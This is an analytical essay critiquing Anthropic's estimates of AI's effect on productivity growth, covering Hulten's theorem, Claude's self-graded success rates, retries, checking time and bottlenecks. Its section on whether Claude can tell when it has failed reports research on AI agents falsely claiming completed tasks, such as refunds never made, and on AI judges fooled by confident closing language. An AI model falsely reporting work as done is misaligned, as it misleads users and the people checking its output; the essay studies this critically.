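A gain of zero is surely too low for some rare tasks. A task may be rare in conversations with Claude because few people have the job, or because the people who do it have been slow to try AI. Neither is a good reason to count the gain as zero in a calculation that weights tasks by wages and assumes that everyone eventually adopts AI. Counting part of the estimated gain for rare tasks, in proportion to the strength of the evidence, would produce an estimate between 1.8 and 5 percentage points. Anthropic has not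 published any estimates in that range, so it is hard to say whether the result would be nearer 2 or 4.

### Whether the theorem suits fivefold speedups

Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, but a fivefold speedup is large. In an endnote to the November paper, Anthropic acknowledges that the theorem is a first-order approximation and cites the main academic treatment of its limits, Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). That paper shows that the approximation can become much worse as changes get larger.

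The theorem treats each producer's share of the economy as fixed, but a large change in productivity alters prices, and the shares change as buyers respond. Baqaee and Farhi derive a correction that grows with the square of the log productivity gain. The log gain from a fivefold speedup is 17 times that from a 10% improvement, so the correction is nearly 300 times as large. It may therefore matter here, even though economists can safely ignore it for ordinary productivity growth.

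The correction can raise or lower the estimate, depending on how easily people can replace one product or task with another. If they need a certain amount of each, the theorem overstates the benefit of large improvements, because the parts that have not improved limit the overall gain. If they can easily switch to whatever has improved most, the theorem understates the benefit.

In a 40-hour week, the accountants in the example above spend 8 hours writing reports, 4 hours checking figures and 28 hours on other work. Anthropic's formula implies that with AI, they still spend 8 hours a week on reports but write five times as many. On this assumption, their output rises by 48%.

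Suppose instead that their clients need reports, checks and other work in the same proportions as before. The reports now take 1.6 hours and the checks take 2, so the old week's work takes 31.6 hours. If the accountants use the remaining 8.4 hours to do more of everything, their output rises by only 27%. If AI sped up both tasks by only 10%, the two assumptions would give almost the same increase, 2.9% and 2.8%.

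Large speedups do not by themselves make the 1.8 figure wrong. Baqaee and Farhi show that the theorem is exact for changes of any size in one special case, called Cobb-Douglas, where spending shares stay the same however much productivity changes. For Anthropic's calculation, this means that workers divide their time between tasks as before and each occupation keeps its share of total wages. Under those conditions, adding up the logarithms gives the right answer even for a twentyfold speedup. But the example of the accountant who writes five times as many reports suggests that the conditions are often unrealistic.

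Baqaee and Farhi's evidence on whole industries suggests that the theorem tends to overstate large gains. They calculate that US TFP grew by 20 percentage points less between 1948 and 2014 than it would have if industries' shares had stayed fixed, because spending shifted toward industries with slow productivity growth. They also find that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with the 0.23% that the theorem alone would give.

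This evidence only partly applies to Anthropic's estimate. A household can't easily replace electricity with haircuts, but a manager may be able to replace some meetings with well-prepared reports. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within the same industry are usually substitutes, even though industries are not. Tasks within a job may or may not be substitutes, and this probably differs between jobs.

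Korinek and colleagues, including McCrory, assume in their September model that tasks cannot easily replace one another. They also count AI use separately each time someone performs a task, so some contract reviews can involve AI while others do not. The November calculation does not allow for this variation.

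## How Claude's success rate was measured

Anthropic based its success rates on one yes-or-no question that Claude answered about each transcript in the January samples. Its *Data Documentation* describes the measure only as "Whether the task was successfully completed". If someone asks for a market report and gets a good draft with two wrong figures, Claude has to count it as either a success or a failure. The same applies to a long conversation in which Claude solves three of the user's four problems.

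Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the responses, most of which it had also written. Appel and colleagues had it write out its reasoning for the time estimates, but not for its verdicts on success.

### How Anthropic tested the measure

For Claude.ai, Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. Users had sent feedback on these conversations, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. For the API, it used a mix of internal and synthetic data. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that neither set fully represents real traffic. People may be more likely to send feedback when they are very pleased or annoyed, so the Claude.ai conversations may have had clearer outcomes than usual.

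The researchers tried several versions of their questions, revised some and dropped those that did badly. A simple classifier for success matched the human ratings better than "a nuanced, complex" one. This is plausible, since detailed criteria give a model more chances to depart from a person's overall impression, but with so few transcripts it could also be luck. Appel and colleagues do not report how many transcripts they used, how often Claude agreed with the researcher, or whether Claude's mistaken ratings were mostly too generous or too harsh.

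Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for the success rate, meaning that tasks with higher scores tend to go better, even if the percentages are off. It has outside evidence for some of its other measures. For example, Claude's estimate of the schooling a prompt requires correlates with the education of workers in the matching occupation. Anthropic offers no similar check for the success rate.

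Directional accuracy is enough for ranking tasks, but the growth calculation uses the percentages themselves. Two kinds of error affect them:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes recognized + (1 − true rate) × share of failures passed as successes

Suppose Claude recognizes 90% of real successes but also counts 40% of failures as successes. A task with a true success rate of 60% would score 70%, and a task with a true rate of 50% would score 65%. Claude would rank the two tasks correctly, but both scores would be too high and the gap between them would be half its real size. By comparison, sampling error in a sample of a million would move the overall rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

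### The results

Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. The table gives the main rates that Appel and colleagues report.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| Claude.ai: managing personal life | 78% |
| Claude.ai: software development | 61% |
| Claude.ai: tasks needing less than a high school education | 70% |
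| Claude.ai: tasks needing a college education | 66% |
| All API records | 49% |
| API: tasks under an hour | about 60% |
| API: tasks of five hours or more | about 45% |

Appel and colleagues attribute the gap in success rate between software and personal requests to a difference in difficulty. Claude estimated that the software prompts took 13.8 years of schooling to understand and the personal ones 9.1. Part of the gap may instead come from how visible failures are. A programmer whose code doesn't run will often paste the error message into the chat, while someone who gets a poor meal plan may never mention it.

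Claude's measured success rate falls only four points from the simplest tasks to college-level ones, such as developing analysis plans. The true decline is probably steeper, because Claude is likely to miss more errors in advanced work than in answers to basic questions about products.

Countries whose users write more sophisticated prompts have lower success rates. Appel and colleagues suggest this may be because educated users attempt harder tasks. Among US states, more sophisticated prompts are associated with higher success rates, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once they control for other characteristics of the conversations.

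Appel and colleagues also used the success rates to estimate how much of each occupation's working day Claude could handle. Radiologists ranked higher on this measure than on the number of tasks covered, because Claude had high success rates on their two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports. Some of the conversations behind those rates may have come from patients asking about their own scans. Claude might count a clear, fluent explanation of a scan as a success even if a radiologist would disagree with it.

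### Success on longer tasks

Appel and colleagues plotted each O*NET task's success rate against the time a professional would need to do it without AI, then fitted a straight line for each platform. The API line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The Claude.ai line falls much more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

The 3.5-hour figure lies within the range of the API data. The researchers extrapolated the 19-hour figure by extending the Claude.ai line beyond the tasks they had observed until it reached 50%. If that line starts at around 70%, it falls by only about one percentage point per extra hour, so a small error in the success rates would change the 19-hour figure a lot. If Claude's verdicts were five points too generous throughout, the line would reach 50% at about 14 hours instead. Success might also fall faster or slower on tasks longer than those in the data.

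Each point on the chart represents averages for O*NET tasks, so neither figure means that Claude completes half of all jobs of that length. A task that averages 3.5 hours may consist mostly of one-hour jobs and a few that would take days. The times are also Claude's own estimates, and Claude underestimated the length of long jobs in Anthropic's test on software tickets.

The average API record involves 1.7 hours of work and the overall success rate is 49%, yet the fitted line is still above 50% at 1.7 hours. The use of task averages probably explains this difference. The overall rate counts every record equally, while the chart may give a rare task as much weight as a common one. Debugging alone makes up one in ten API records, and if the success rate for software work is as far below average on the API as it is on Claude.ai, this work would lower the overall rate more than the line.

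Anthropic compares these figures with METR's time horizon for Sonnet 4.5, which is about two hours on a fixed set of tasks. It says its own are longer because users can split a complex job into steps and correct Claude along the way, and because they tend to bring tasks they are confident will work. The first reason applies mainly to Claude.ai, where the researchers can see the whole conversation.

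### Whether Claude can tell when it has failed

A model that makes a mistake because it lacks some knowledge will probably miss the same mistake when it reads the transcript. It may also take a confident answer as a sign of success, and there is direct evidence that Sonnet 4.5 does this.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI agents that said they had finished a task when they had not. In one benchmark, an airline's customer service agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani gave five language models a mix of these false successes and real ones, and measured how well each model could tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50%.

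Sonnet 4.5 scored 58% when it read the full transcript and decided whether the agent had completed the task, the setup closest to Anthropic's method. Its best score was 64%, after Advani removed the agent's closing message. No other model scored above 58% under any of the prompts. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the complete task specification didn't help much either (63%). Advani concludes that the models treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent did the work.

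This could make a large difference to Anthropic's success rate. Among the failures of the two Claude models in Advani's data, 30% to 35% were false successes. If a third of Claude's failures on Claude.ai were false successes, and the classifier passed all of them but made no other errors, a measured rate of 67% would mean a true rate of only about 50%. That is close to a worst case for this type of error, because much of what people ask for on Claude.ai is an explanation or a piece of writing. The classifier can read these directly, so its rating depends less on Claude's claim to have done something.

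Other researchers report much better results for AI judges. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the judges were right in about 86% to 95% of cases on benchmarks not used to choose the judge. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that people and AI judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported what the agent said.

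These results are compatible with Advani's. False successes made up only 6% of runs in Advani's customer service data, because most runs succeeded and many of the failures were obvious. A judge that missed every false success but got everything else right would still be 94% accurate, so high overall accuracy does not rule out the errors that would most inflate Anthropic's figure. The judges of mobile agents could also use screenshots, which often show the result of an action, while a chat transcript may contain only Claude's description of it.

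Judges can be too harsh as well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* lists cases in which an agent had changed a setting or deleted an item, but the judge saw no sign of it. If Claude misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a measured success rate of 67% would mean a true rate of 71%. We think the measured rate for Claude.ai is more likely to be too high than too low, given how poorly Sonnet 4.5 did on confident false claims, but Anthropic's published evidence does not show which is the case.

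#### What users leave unsaid

A user's complaint would help Claude recognize a failure, but most users don't complain. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and many left. The 63% is not comparable with Anthropic's figures, because the study used much older models and a different definition of failure.

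Potts and Sudhof used a judge far more capable than the models it was judging, an advantage Anthropic lacked. They say this gap allowed the judge to detect failures reliably, and that monitoring the newest models is harder because no such gap exists.

They also found that agreement between models depended on the method of judging. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 classified failures directly from the transcripts, they agreed 86% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when both worked from a list of signals that AI models had already picked out, such as the user expressing frustration. Some of that increase came from both models reading the same list. Anthropic's classifier worked directly from transcripts, and Appel and colleagues had found that this simpler approach agreed better with a person's judgments. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because two models can agree and both be wrong.

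Failures that appear only after the conversation ends make the measured success rate too high, unless Claude also counts a similar number of good answers as failures.

The measured success rate also depends on how strict the standard is. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked whether AI customer service agents had followed the required procedures as well as reached the right result. Under this stricter standard, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. An employer might hold an employee's work to a similar standard, which a yes-or-no question about completing the task may not capture.

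### Why the API rate is lower

In its January summary, Anthropic describes API tasks as "typically more challenging" than those on Claude.ai, though it estimates that they are shorter. Appel and colleagues suggest a different reason for the 18-point gap: Claude.ai users can clarify their requests and correct Claude's mistakes before the conversation ends.

There is good evidence that users do this. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's analysis tool to study 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. They found friction, defined broadly as anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of these cases. When users corrected Claude or supplied missing information, the friction led to clarification, progress or learning 62% of the time.

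A single API record may end before any such correction, or come from the middle of a job. A coding agent might send separate requests to find a file, edit it and run the tests. If it repairs a program in five requests and only the last response looks finished, Claude could record four failures and one success for a job that went well. Claude could also record a success for every step that looks fine, even if the finished program doesn't work.

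On balance, the single-exchange format probably makes the API rate too low. The size of the effect is unknown, and the errors that make Claude's verdicts too generous also apply to the API, so the true rate could be above or below 49%.

The Claude.ai rate has the opposite problem, because it doesn't account for the effort behind a success. A conversation where Claude gets the answer right on the tenth attempt counts the same as one where it does so on the first. Shao and colleagues also found that users significantly reworked Claude's output in about half or more of the conversations at every level of importance, from trivial to high-stakes.

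Their findings also come from AI classifications. In an early test on ten conversations for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the researchers' own labels only 56% of the time. The researchers revised the prompts until the match was perfect, which shows how much a classifier's results can depend on the wording of its prompt. But they tested the revised prompts on the same conversations, so the final score doesn't show how accurate the labels were on new ones.

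### Tasks that users don't bring to Claude

As with the time savings, even perfectly accurate verdicts would cover only the work people chose to give Claude. Appel and colleagues note that if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed rates "will overstate true capability" across all the tasks they could have brought. When choosing tasks, users also consider how long the problem takes to explain and how much time they would save if Claude succeeded.

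Suppose accountants give Claude the tidier half of their reconciliations, and it succeeds on 67% of them. If it would succeed on only 40% of the messier half, its success rate across all reconciliations would be about 54%. The growth calculation would still use 67% for all of them.

Selection also makes it hard to follow progress over time. As models improve, people may bring harder versions of the same task, so the success rate could stay flat or even fall. Appel and colleagues say there is no guarantee that a better model would look better on their chart of success against task length. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem but can't show how AI performs on the work people choose to do with it.

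### Success in the later 2026 reports

For its March 2026 report, Anthropic applied the same measure to a new sample from 5 to 12 February, after the release of Opus 4.5. It found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had about a 10% higher success rate than newer users.

The difference was about five percentage points. It shrank to about three when Anthropic compared users doing the same narrowly defined task, which suggests that experienced users do better partly because they choose different tasks. The difference rose to about four after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

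Experienced users may have learned to get better results from Claude. If so, the success rate should rise as more people gain experience, and the growth estimate, which holds users' skill fixed, would be too low. Anthropic also gives less encouraging explanations. The first people to sign up may have been more technical to begin with, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving only the more successful users in the sample. Experienced users may also write clearer requests, which make it easier for Claude to conclude that it has met them.

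The March figures are weak evidence that Claude's overall success rate had fallen since November. A five-point difference is a 10% relative difference only if newer users succeed about half the time, well below the 67% for all Claude.ai conversations in November. Anthropic does not discuss a fall, and tasks on Claude.ai had become slightly simpler by February, which should if anything have raised the rate. Rounding could explain part of the discrepancy, and a different mix of conversations might explain the rest.

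The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report contains no success rate and does not update the 3.5-hour and 19-hour figures, which Anthropic said in January it would keep tracking. Anthropic writes that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because more of Claude's work now happens in long sessions where it acts on its own.

The June report includes a new classifier that identifies what each conversation produced, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code. It found an output in 93% of chats and sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent product. That figure is much higher than the January success rate, but it doesn't measure the quality of the output.

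Anthropic's new survey provides some evidence that does not depend on Claude's verdicts. Among about 9,700 regular users, 86% said AI had made their work faster and 69% said it had improved the quality. These answers are about people's work in general, so they can't confirm a success rate for individual conversations. But Anthropic has linked the survey responses to usage data, and it could ask users whether particular conversations had succeeded and compare their answers with Claude's. That would test the measure much better than one researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts.

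## How failure rates entered the calculation

The January report changes one term in the November formula. Appel and colleagues multiply each task's log gain by that task's success rate before adding up the tasks:

annual gain = 1/10 × Σ over occupations [wage share × Σ over tasks (time share × success rate × log gain)]

The rest of the calculation stays the same, so a success rate of 100% on every task would give 1.8 again.

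An 80% time saving on a task is a fivefold speedup, or a log gain of 1.61. Multiplying that gain by the overall Claude.ai success rate of 67% reduces it to 1.08, a speedup of 2.9x. Multiplying it by the API success rate of 49% reduces it to 0.79, a speedup of 2.2x. An hour's work that takes 12 minutes with Claude therefore counts as taking about 20 minutes at the Claude.ai rate and 27 at the API rate.

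Appel and colleagues describe the adjustment for failures in three ways, each of which would give a different answer. In the main text they say they multiply "time savings" by success rates, in a chart caption they say they discount "speedups", and in an endnote they define the gain as a difference in logarithms. For the same task at 67% success, multiplying the time saving by the success rate would give a log gain of 0.77, and multiplying the speedup would give 1.21. The endnote is the most specific of the three descriptions and best fits the Claude.ai total.

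### The steps from 1.8 to 1.2 and 1.0

Multiplying 1.8 by the overall success rates gives 1.21 for Claude.ai and 0.88 for the API. The first figure matches the reported 1.2, but the second is below the reported 1.0. Rounding can't account for the difference. Even if the API estimate fell from 1.85 to 0.95, the largest drop that rounding allows, the implied average success rate would be 51%, still above the overall rate. The unrounded figures could imply a rate from 51% to 60%, with 56% as the central value.

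The two averages differ because they use different weights. The 49% average counts every API record equally, so tasks with heavy traffic affect it a lot. The growth calculation weights each task's success rate by the task's share of the unadjusted gain, which depends on wages, working time and the size of the speedup.

Suppose half of API records involve coding and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half succeed 58% of the time. The overall success rate is 49%. If coding contributes a fifth of the unadjusted gain, the success rate weighted by contribution to the gain is 54%, and the adjusted total is 0.98, which rounds to 1.0. These success rates are invented, but coding does make up about half of API traffic, and software developers contributed 19% of the gain in the November estimate.

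Records of very rare tasks may also contribute to the gap, because they count toward the 49% but the cut-off for rare tasks excludes them from the growth estimate. Weighting by speedup should have the opposite effect and lower the average success rate, since Appel and colleagues find that more complex tasks have larger speedups and lower success rates. On the API, the other differences in weighting evidently have a larger effect.

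### What a failed attempt costs

The effect of Claude's failures on productivity depends on how often they happen, which the success rate measures, and on what the worker does next. Anthropic's rule gives a failed attempt a log gain of zero, as though the worker had done that case at the usual speed without AI. Because Anthropic averages these log gains, its estimate is much larger than it would be if it added up the minutes the worker spends, including those spent doing the failed cases by hand.

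The table compares four illustrative rules for an hour-long task that takes 12 minutes with Claude. Only the first rule is Anthropic's. The last two columns give the gain as a share of the unadjusted log gain of 1.61.

| Rule | Average minutes, 67% success | Average minutes, 49% success | Share of gain, 67% | Share of gain, 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's: log gain × success rate | 20.4 | 27.3 | 67% | 49% |
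| Retry until it works | 17.9 | 24.5 | 75% | 56% |
| Do failed cases by hand, no time lost on the attempt | 27.8 | 36.5 | 48% | 31% |
| Do failed cases by hand after a wasted attempt | 31.8 | 42.6 | 39% | 21% |

#### Retrying

If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a worker needs on average 1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5 attempts at the Claude.ai success rate and about two at the API rate. At 12 minutes per attempt, the task takes 17.9 and 24.5 minutes respectively. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in an economic model of how companies divide work between people and AI. In that model, the time per attempt includes writing the prompt and checking the result.

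Treating attempts as independent may be too optimistic, since a model that lacks the knowledge for a task will probably fail at it again. But a user who has seen one bad answer can write a better second prompt, which would make retrying take less time than the formula implies.

#### Doing the failed cases by hand

If the worker can tell at once that Claude will fail, and loses no time on the attempt, the average time at 67% success is 0.67 × 12 + 0.33 × 60 = 27.8 minutes. If the worker finds out only after spending the 12 minutes, every case includes those minutes and a third of cases need another hour, so the average is 12 + 0.33 × 60 = 31.8 minutes.

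Under either version, the failures limit the total speedup. A worker who does a third of cases by hand can finish them all at most three times as fast, even if Claude does the rest instantly. At 49% success, the limit is about twofold. Anthropic's rule has no such limit and turns a 20x speedup at 67% success into 7.4x.

Anthropic's rule would be right if workers kept dividing their time as before between the cases Claude can do and the cases it can't. Someone who used to write 100 reports in 100 hours would still spend 67 hours on the first kind, producing 335 reports, and 33 hours on the second, producing 33. The original estimate also assumed fixed time shares, but that assumption is harder to defend for cases of the same task, because a company with 100 clients needs 100 reports, including the 33 that Claude gets wrong.

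Failed attempts can also make using AI slower than working by hand. If Claude saves only 20% of the time and succeeds in 67% of cases, the hour-long task takes 48 minutes with Claude plus an average of 20 minutes of repair, for a total of 68 minutes. Under Anthropic's rule, this would still count as a gain, because multiplying a positive time saving by a success rate never makes it negative. Workers would presumably stop using AI for that task, and the gain would be zero.

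#### Effect on the totals

Anthropic's own totals imply success rates of 67% on Claude.ai and 56% on the API. At those rates, if every task had a fivefold speedup, retrying failed tasks would give growth estimates of about 1.4 percentage points for Claude.ai and 1.1 for the API. Doing those tasks by hand after the failed attempt would give 0.7 and 0.5. The published estimates of 1.2 and 1.0 are toward the upper end of these ranges. Larger speedups would widen the ranges by raising the estimates for retrying and lowering those for work by hand.

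The choice of rule also affects which tasks appear to gain most. Appel and colleagues say that complex tasks still show larger gains after the adjustment. But if workers did the failed tasks by hand and lost no time on the failed AI attempts, AI would save about 61% of the time on both college-level tasks (12x speedup, 66% success) and high-school-level tasks (9x speedup, probably about 69% success). The more complex tasks would then show no larger gain.

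#### A published comparison

OpenAI has published formulas for two of these rules. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time experts would save by using GPT-5. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its work to theirs 39% of the time.

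The speedup fell from 90x to 1.12x when the calculation included review and had the expert do the whole task by hand after an unsatisfactory attempt. With repeated attempts, it was 1.39x. Anthropic's rule would give 1.64x from the same figures if the time with AI included the review, and 5.8x if it did not. A win rate is a stricter standard than Claude's success rate, so the low speedups don't apply to Anthropic's data. But the comparison shows that the treatment of failures and review can affect the estimate more than the model's raw speed.

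*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, points out that the 1.12x speedup assumes the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch. If the expert could fix losing drafts instantly, the speedup would be 3.56x. The data don't show where in that range the true figure lies, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure how long repairs take.

### Anthropic's defense of its rule

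Anthropic acknowledges in an endnote that there are "certainly other ways to adjust based on task reliability", and explains why it multiplies the gain by the success rate. A task may consist of sub-tasks, some of which suit AI better than others. If workers use AI only on the sub-tasks where it is effective, this adjustment measures how much of the task AI speeds up.

In an hour of report writing, for example, Claude might be good at the summaries and tables, which take 40 minutes, and bad at the recommendations, which take 20. A worker who knows this uses Claude only for the summaries and tables and never has to recover from a failure. The log gain for the report is then two-thirds of the full gain, which is close to what Anthropic's rule gives at a success rate of 67%.

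Claude judged that a third of Claude.ai conversations and half of API records had failed, so many users evidently did not know in advance what would work. If workers had used Claude only where it was effective, as a skilled user might, their measured success rate would have been close to 100%.

Anthropic could reply that the estimate covers a decade, during which people will learn which tasks not to give AI. Its later finding that experienced users succeed somewhat more often gives this some support, but the estimate assumes that people's skill in using AI stays at its late-2025 level.

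Even with perfect foresight, the success rate may be the wrong measure of how much of a task AI can do. It leaves out any sub-tasks that people never brought to Claude, and it counts conversations instead of hours. If a task has two one-hour conversations with a 60% chance of success for every five-hour one with a 45% chance, the average success rate is 55%, but only 49% of the hours belong to successful work. The 60% and 45% rates are close to the ones Appel and colleagues report for short and long API tasks.

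The defense also holds only if workers produce more of the sub-tasks that AI speeds up without needing more of the others. A report with five times as many tables and the same number of recommendations is not five times as useful. If every report needs tables and recommendations in fixed proportions, the gain falls to what it would be if workers did the failed cases by hand and lost no time to the failures, which is 48% of the unadjusted log gain at a success rate of 67%. Demirer and colleagues assume fixed proportions like these in their model of a company's workflow.

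Their model also casts doubt on the idea that efficient workers avoid using AI for sub-tasks where it is unreliable. In one example, three consecutive steps take 25, 6 and 8 minutes by hand (the units are arbitrary). AI succeeds on the first step 95% of the time, on the second 30% and on the third 90%. Considered alone, the second step is quicker by hand. But a worker who gives AI all three steps has to check only the final result, which takes 4 minutes per attempt. All three steps succeed together 26% of the time, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. Doing the first two steps by hand and using AI for the third would take 35.4 minutes on average.

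AI can therefore save a lot of time even with a low success rate, when attempts take little time and failures are easy to spot. The worker in this example gets a speedup of 2.5x over the 39 minutes the task takes by hand. Anthropic's rule would give 1.8x, so its deduction can be too large as well as too small.

### Published criticism

Published commentary has mostly repeated the lower totals. The Decoder reports them without discussing the losses a failure causes. The closest outside critique is Adhikari's comparison with Acemoglu. Adhikari questions the speedups because Claude estimates them and users choose tasks that suit it, but does not challenge the multiplication by success rates. The article gives the adjusted range as 0.7 to 1.2 points, which leaves out Anthropic's lowest figure, 0.6, for API data with both failures and bottlenecks included.

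Adhikari does discuss a related difference between the two estimates. Acemoglu counts only about a quarter of the tasks that AI could do, reasoning that the rest would not be worth doing with AI at current costs. Adhikari gives the example of a paralegal for whom AI saves five minutes on a short draft but adds setup and error review. Anthropic makes no such deduction because, according to Adhikari, people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worthwhile.

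The success rates weaken that explanation. People decide to try Claude before they know whether it will succeed, so a failed conversation is evidence only that they expected a benefit. Repeated use of Claude for the same kind of work would be better evidence of an actual benefit.

### Time spent checking

Appel and colleagues introduce the adjustment by writing that the benefits will be smaller than the raw speedups suggest "if workers must validate AI output", and they use the success rate to gauge how much this matters. But checking is a different problem from failure, and a success rate does not measure how long it takes. If a lawyer spends an hour confirming that a contract summary is correct, Anthropic's rule deducts nothing for that hour. The rule removes the whole gain when a script crashes, even if the programmer notices within seconds.

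The estimate already included some time for checking, because Anthropic had prompted Claude to allow for reviewing output when it estimated the user's time. The January adjustment does not add time for checking that doesn't appear in the transcript.

For the hour-long task, Anthropic's deduction is equivalent to adding 8 minutes of work to every case at a 67% success rate, or 15 minutes at 49%. Whether this covers the missing checks depends on the work. In GDPval, review took 27% as long as doing the task by hand. At that proportion, reviewing the hour-long task would take 16 minutes, raising the time with Claude from 12 to 28 minutes and cutting the log gain to 47% of its original size even if Claude never failed.

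This is probably too pessimistic for most conversations. The GDPval review times come from graders seeing a task for the first time, while Claude's users know what they asked for, and their 12 minutes may already include some review. But if checking took that long and workers then redid the failures by hand, the hour-long task would take 48 minutes at 67% success and 59 minutes at the API rate of 49%, which would leave almost no time saved.

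Better models may also reduce checking time less than their success rates suggest. In Lijo's model, a worker searches a draft for an error until further searching is no longer worth the time:

checking time = average time to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later if it is missed. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The worker should check for about 20 minutes when the failure rate is 51% and about 18 when it is 33%. Even at 5%, the worker should check for 9 minutes.

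In the model, every failure stays hidden until someone finds it, so the model fits a wrong figure in a report better than a program that won't run. Lijo tested it on an AI reviewer, which checked more when told that the error rate was higher. But in 96% of cases the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, instead of adjusting gradually as the formula predicts. The experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about people.

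There is also some risk of counting the time lost to failures twice. Lijo admits making this mistake in an earlier benchmark proposal, which added time for redoing bad drafts even though the recorded times already included the repairs. At a draft error rate of 30%, the double counting understated the time saved by about 30 percentage points.

Anthropic's calculation has a milder version of the problem. If a user fixes Claude's mistake during the conversation, Claude can count the conversation as a success, and the calculation reflects the repair only in the user's time. If a conversation fails after a long attempt, it can raise the task's median time and also lowers its success rate. This double counting is probably small, because the median limits the influence of unusually long conversations.

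### Errors that nobody notices

All the rules in the table assume that the worker finds out about a failure. If nobody notices a wrong figure in a market report, the worker spends no time fixing it and saves the full 48 minutes, but the error later causes problems for a colleague or client.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who redo a task only when they detect an error. Checking more carefully catches more errors but takes more effort, and employers can't see how much checking each worker does. The paper shows that a small difference in the ability to catch errors can lead one worker to check AI's output and another to accept it unchecked. Two workers with the same measured success rate could therefore produce work of very different quality.

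If an error goes unnoticed and Claude also misses it when reading the transcript, Anthropic's calculation counts the conversation as a success and credits it with the full gain. If Claude catches the error, the gain is zero. Neither case allows for a loss, although an unnoticed error can waste more time than the AI saved.

Lijo proposes measuring this with a break-even cost, the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If AI saves 48 minutes and one more case in ten ends in an unnoticed error, the break-even cost is 480 minutes, so AI saves time overall if each of those errors takes less than eight hours to deal with. That is plausible for most memos but not for a wrong diagnosis or a security flaw, and the estimate does not distinguish between them.

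People make mistakes too, so the number of extra errors Claude makes matters. Anthropic deducts Claude's failures but assumes that a professional working without AI always succeeds. If professionals got 10% of cases wrong, Claude.ai's 67% success rate should be compared with 90%, and the deduction for failures would be too large. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their own formulas also leave out human errors, as well as the harm from catastrophic AI mistakes, which has the opposite effect on the estimate.

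Over a decade, the share of errors that nobody notices could grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives companies a reason to use output they haven't checked. Lijo's experiment shows how errors can go unnoticed when a reviewer trusts an AI too much. The reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, when 30% did. It checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than a correctly informed reviewer, and let an error through in 22.5% of cases, while the correctly informed reviewer let none through. It also took less time, so a measure based only on time would have counted its work as improved.

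### Partial successes

A failed conversation may still leave the user with something useful, such as a report that needs one section rewritten. Anthropic's rule counts this as no gain. It also counts the full gain for a "success" that needs another half hour of editing after the chat ends.

GDPval suggests that partial successes are common. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to re-grade GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new grader thought GPT-5's version was better than the expert's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that work, the speedup with one attempt would be about 2.2x instead of 1.12x, with the same model and the same review time.

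*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, likewise finds higher success rates when a lower quality score counts as success. Claude's yes-or-no question sets no explicit standard for success, so it is unclear how much work would remain after a typical failure.

For a fivefold speedup, Anthropic's rule gives about the right answer if a failed attempt leaves the worker with 42% of the job still to do at the Claude.ai success rate, or 50% at the API rate. This seems plausible for a draft or an analysis, but less so for code that has to work as a whole. For a 20-fold speedup, the remaining work would have to be only 26% to 35% of the job, so the rule is most likely to overstate the time saved on tasks with the largest estimated savings.

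## What happens when some tasks cannot be sped up

AI may help a teacher plan lessons in a fifth of the time, but the teacher still spends the same hours in class. Anthropic uses a similar example to introduce its second correction. The original calculation counts a fivefold increase in lesson plans as extra output, even though the school has no more classes to use them in.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, such as one plan per lesson, and extra plans are useless. If σ is 1, the original calculation is right. If σ is above 1, workers can largely replace the slow tasks with the fast ones.

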